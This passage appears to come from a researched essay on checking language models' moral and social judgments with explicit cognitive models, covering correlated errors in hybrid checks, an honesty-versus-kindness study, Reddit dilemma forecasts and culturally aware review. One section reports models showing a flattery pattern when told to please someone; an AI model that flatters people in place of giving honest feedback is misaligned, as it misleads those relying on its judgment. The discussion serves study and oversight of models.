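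A low number of flags can also be misleading, since the check in the last column flags the fewest cases and catches no errors. A less accurate explicit model may make a better check if its errors are independent of the AI system's. One that was wrong in 300 cases would catch 70 of the 100 errors, though reviewers would have to look at 340 cases to find them.

The same problem affects forecasts of how many people will accept an act. Let *f* be the true share, *g* the explicit model's forecast and *h* the language model's. The squared gap between the forecasts is

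$$(h - g)^2 = (h - f)^2 + (g - f)^2 - 2(h - f)(g - f)$$

Agrawal and colleagues used an equivalent formula to work out when a neural network could reveal an explicit model's mistakes. The last term makes the gap smaller when both forecasts err in the same direction. If the language model is 20 points too high and the explicit model is 15 points too high, the forecasts differ by only 5 points, and the errors may go unnoticed. If the explicit model is instead 15 points too low, the forecasts differ by 35 points.

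### Why a hybrid may miss its own language model's mistakes

A hybrid seems attractive as a check because it can take ordinary stories as input. But if the same language model extracts the formula's inputs from the story and also gives the verdict under review, one misreading can make both the formula's result and the verdict wrong.

In the camp case where rain has already ruined the art beside the pool, the language model might overlook the rain and conclude that the child shouldn't cannonball. If it also overlooks the rain when rating the features for the formula, it will rate the splash as ruining the art, and the formula will produce the same verdict. Nobody will review the case because the two verdicts agree.

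The hybrid can still catch errors of judgment. If the language model interprets the story correctly but overestimates how many people would object, a fitted formula may give a more moderate forecast. But this check doesn't catch misreadings of the story, which could be common in unfamiliar cases.

Overall accuracy can't show how serious this problem is. GPT-4 alone and the best hybrids that relied on its ratings each got about 16 percent of the rule-breaking verdicts wrong, but they could have made nearly the same mistakes or almost entirely different ones. A researcher could find out by counting the stories that both got wrong, then repeating the count with human ratings in place of GPT-4's. A drop in shared errors would show how much of the problem comes from how GPT-4 reads the stories.

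Using a second language model as the reader might help, but different models can make the same mistakes. In the study of Dr Bauer, for instance, all five models judged a doctor who reported fraud to be more eager to help others, but people did not. For important cases, people could enter the features themselves. That would be slow, but a random sample would be enough to estimate how many errors the automatic check misses.

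An explicit model may also help to find hard cases when it agrees with the language model. Kim and colleagues found that, across 22,451 decisions by Moral Machine users in the United States, people tended to take longer when the explicit model put the probability of swerving close to 50 percent. A check could therefore send a case for review when the explicit model's prediction is near 50 percent, even if both models predict the same choice.

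### Measuring honesty against kindness

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an explicit model of polite speech to measure how language models handle conflicts between honesty and kindness, such as when a friend asks for an opinion of a terrible cake they baked. The study concerns conversation rather than moral dilemmas, but it shows how an explicit model can serve as a diagnostic for language models.

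The language models read short stories in which someone asks for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. Each story gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars. The models then chose among eight remarks, made from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". The explicit model gives the probability of each remark *u*:

$$P(u) \propto e^{\alpha(\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}})}$$

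*U*<sub>inf</sub> is how well the remark conveys the true opinion, and *U*<sub>soc</sub> is how favourable an opinion the listener will infer from it. *U*<sub>pre</sub> is how well the remark gives the impression the speaker wants to make. The number φ describes that impression, from 0 for someone who cares only about kindness to 1 for someone who cares only about informing. The three ω weights set how much each goal counts, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

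As a simplified example, suppose a speaker can say only "terrible" or "not amazing" and doesn't care what impression they make. "Terrible" scores one point higher on information and one point lower on kindness. With weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness, and α at 4, the speaker says "terrible" 83 percent of the time. A researcher who observes that percentage can work back to the weights.

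However, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with α at 8 would also produce 83 percent, so one percentage can't separate a speaker's priorities from their consistency. The real experiment gives much more information because it has eight remarks and five levels of opinion, but Murthy and colleagues warn that the most important parameters in a model this complex can still be hard to estimate reliably.

They fitted the formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not, meaning they put more weight on appearing informative. Telling the models to be informative raised φ, and telling them to be kind lowered it. The same instructions had a much smaller effect on people in an earlier study, whose φ was 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind.

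Murthy and colleagues also predicted which parameter values would indicate flattery. A flatterer would want to seem kind but care little about being informative or actually being kind, so φ and the weights for those two goals would be low and the weight for impressions would be high. The models from all three companies showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good instead of giving useful feedback. This result is promising, but the models had practically been told to flatter, and the researchers say that models trained to flatter would provide a better test.

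The researchers then tracked smaller open models during training, using two starting models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. A developer who fitted the formula at several points during training could therefore notice an unwanted shift early, and might learn that new feedback alone was unlikely to remove it.

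A diagnostic is informative only if its formula describes the system's answers. On answers held out from fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameter values, which are an easy baseline to beat. If the error refers to the frequency of each remark, 0.03 corresponds to a typical gap of about 17 percentage points. Psychologists wrote the formula for people, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have goals it leaves out.

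A researcher could fit Hank's formula to a language model in the same way. If people accept a deal half the time when the offer is twice the cost of the damage, their β is 2. A language model that accepts half the time when the offer is five times the cost has a β of 5 and gives property more protection than people do. Fitting the formula again after each update would show whether β had changed. But if the language model's answers did not depend on the size of the offer, the fitted β would mean very little, so the researcher would first have to confirm that the formula predicts those answers.

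### Disagreement among the people being predicted

All three uses depend on whose judgments the models are fitted to. Much of the data behind the explicit models comes from people in the United States, including the answers that Kwon and colleagues used to fit their hybrids. If 70 percent of people in one country accept an act and 70 percent in another reject it, a check fitted to the first country's judgments will flag the majority judgment in the second as a mistake.

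People within one community disagree too. In a study of Reddit dilemmas presented at the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), Russo and colleagues compared the spread of opinion among forum users with that in ten language models' answers. GPT models were off by an average of 25 percentage points on the share of users who found an act acceptable, and Claude models by 28. Drawing answers from a mixture of models reduced the gap to 22.

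The researchers also compared the values in people's and models' explanations of their verdicts. They sorted 3,783 expressions into 60 values, such as honesty, care and autonomy. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, but each group's own top ten made up 81.6 percent of value mentions for the models and 35.2 percent for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of mentions for the models and 5.5 percent for people.

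Russo and colleagues then gave the models a prior drawn from human explanations. They counted how often people mentioned each value overall, then adjusted the frequencies for each topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, weighted by these frequencies, and told the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind. The prompt for a dilemma about money might list "fairness, family and honesty" the first time and "autonomy and care" the next.

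This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, it fell from 24 points to 11. The largest improvement, from 31 points to 5, was on the dilemmas that divided people most. The 5-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because always forecasting 50 percent would also miss by only about 5 points on dilemmas where 40 to 60 percent of people accept the act. That strategy doesn't explain the overall result as easily, because it would produce large errors where people largely agreed.

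Profiles built from the six broad concerns of moral foundations theory, instead of the 60 values, brought no improvement. The researchers sampled these profiles in the same way, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the success of the 60 values. People's statements about similar dilemmas were a better prior than an established psychological theory.

But all of these people used one English-language forum. A system that reproduces their disagreements accurately could still misrepresent people who would never post there.

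### Human judgment as a standard or as one input

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) takes human judgment as the standard. The researchers used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine users to learn each user's preferences, then combined those preferences into a single model that can choose an option in a new dilemma. They tested the model against a simulated election in which an option earns points for each rival ranked below it, and counted the model as correct if it picked the election's winner.

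Developers have good reason to consider public moral judgment when they design AI systems. There is no universally accepted set of answers to moral questions, and the people who will live with a system's decisions have a claim to influence them. If developers ignore public judgment, their own opinions are likely to take its place, with much less scrutiny. Surveys also give a system a clear target that outsiders can check.

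But survey answers contain prejudices as well as considered judgments. Moral Machine users favoured physically fit people over overweight ones, and in later experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, people were less willing to save criminals than other humans. A larger sample would measure these preferences more precisely but would not make them fairer. Moral Machine users also chose to take part, so even a very large sample of them may not represent the public.

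An explicit model makes it easier to find and remove prejudices learned from survey answers. If a fitted formula gives 1 point for each life saved and an extra 0.3 if the person is physically fit, a developer can see the 0.3 and set it to zero, accepting that the formula will then predict people's answers slightly less well. The survey can't determine which preferences are prejudices, so somebody still has to decide. The developer must also check that the formula doesn't keep part of the preference for fit people through a correlated feature, such as youth.

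In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that tests should assess whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent, rather than compare its answers with a definitive key, because reasonable people disagree about moral questions. On this view, when a model's answer differs from the majority's, evaluators should examine its argument, which may be sound. But judges must then agree on what is reasonable, and Kilov's study of relevant features found only moderate agreement among judges comparing answers.

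Haas, Sydney Levine and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities address the same problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter.

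The roadmap calls for new questions that can't have appeared in language models' training data, including some designed to mislead a system that guesses what the questioner wants to hear. Researchers should ask each question in several formats, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They should also vary one detail at a time. For example, lying to a spouse becomes more acceptable when the lie keeps a surprise party secret, but not when the day changes from Monday to Tuesday. Explicit models could help because each one specifies which details should change the verdict and by how much.

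Such a test still needs a target for how large the change should be. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could make a language model more or less responsive to context by altering its internal activity while it answered. They suggest that a legal AI system might need to keep strictly to rules, while a personal assistant might give more weight to close relationships. A developer who can make this adjustment has to decide how much a relationship should count, and matching people's average response is only one option.

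To account for differences between cultures, Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to write culturally specific tests. A check could use the results without treating one population as the standard. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country accept an act, 55 percent in a second and 20 percent in a third. If the system classifies the act as unacceptable, the check could show that most people in the third country agree and most in the other two disagree. It could give its strongest warning only when most people in all three countries reject the system's verdict. A reviewer would still need to examine those cases, because a prejudice can be common everywhere.
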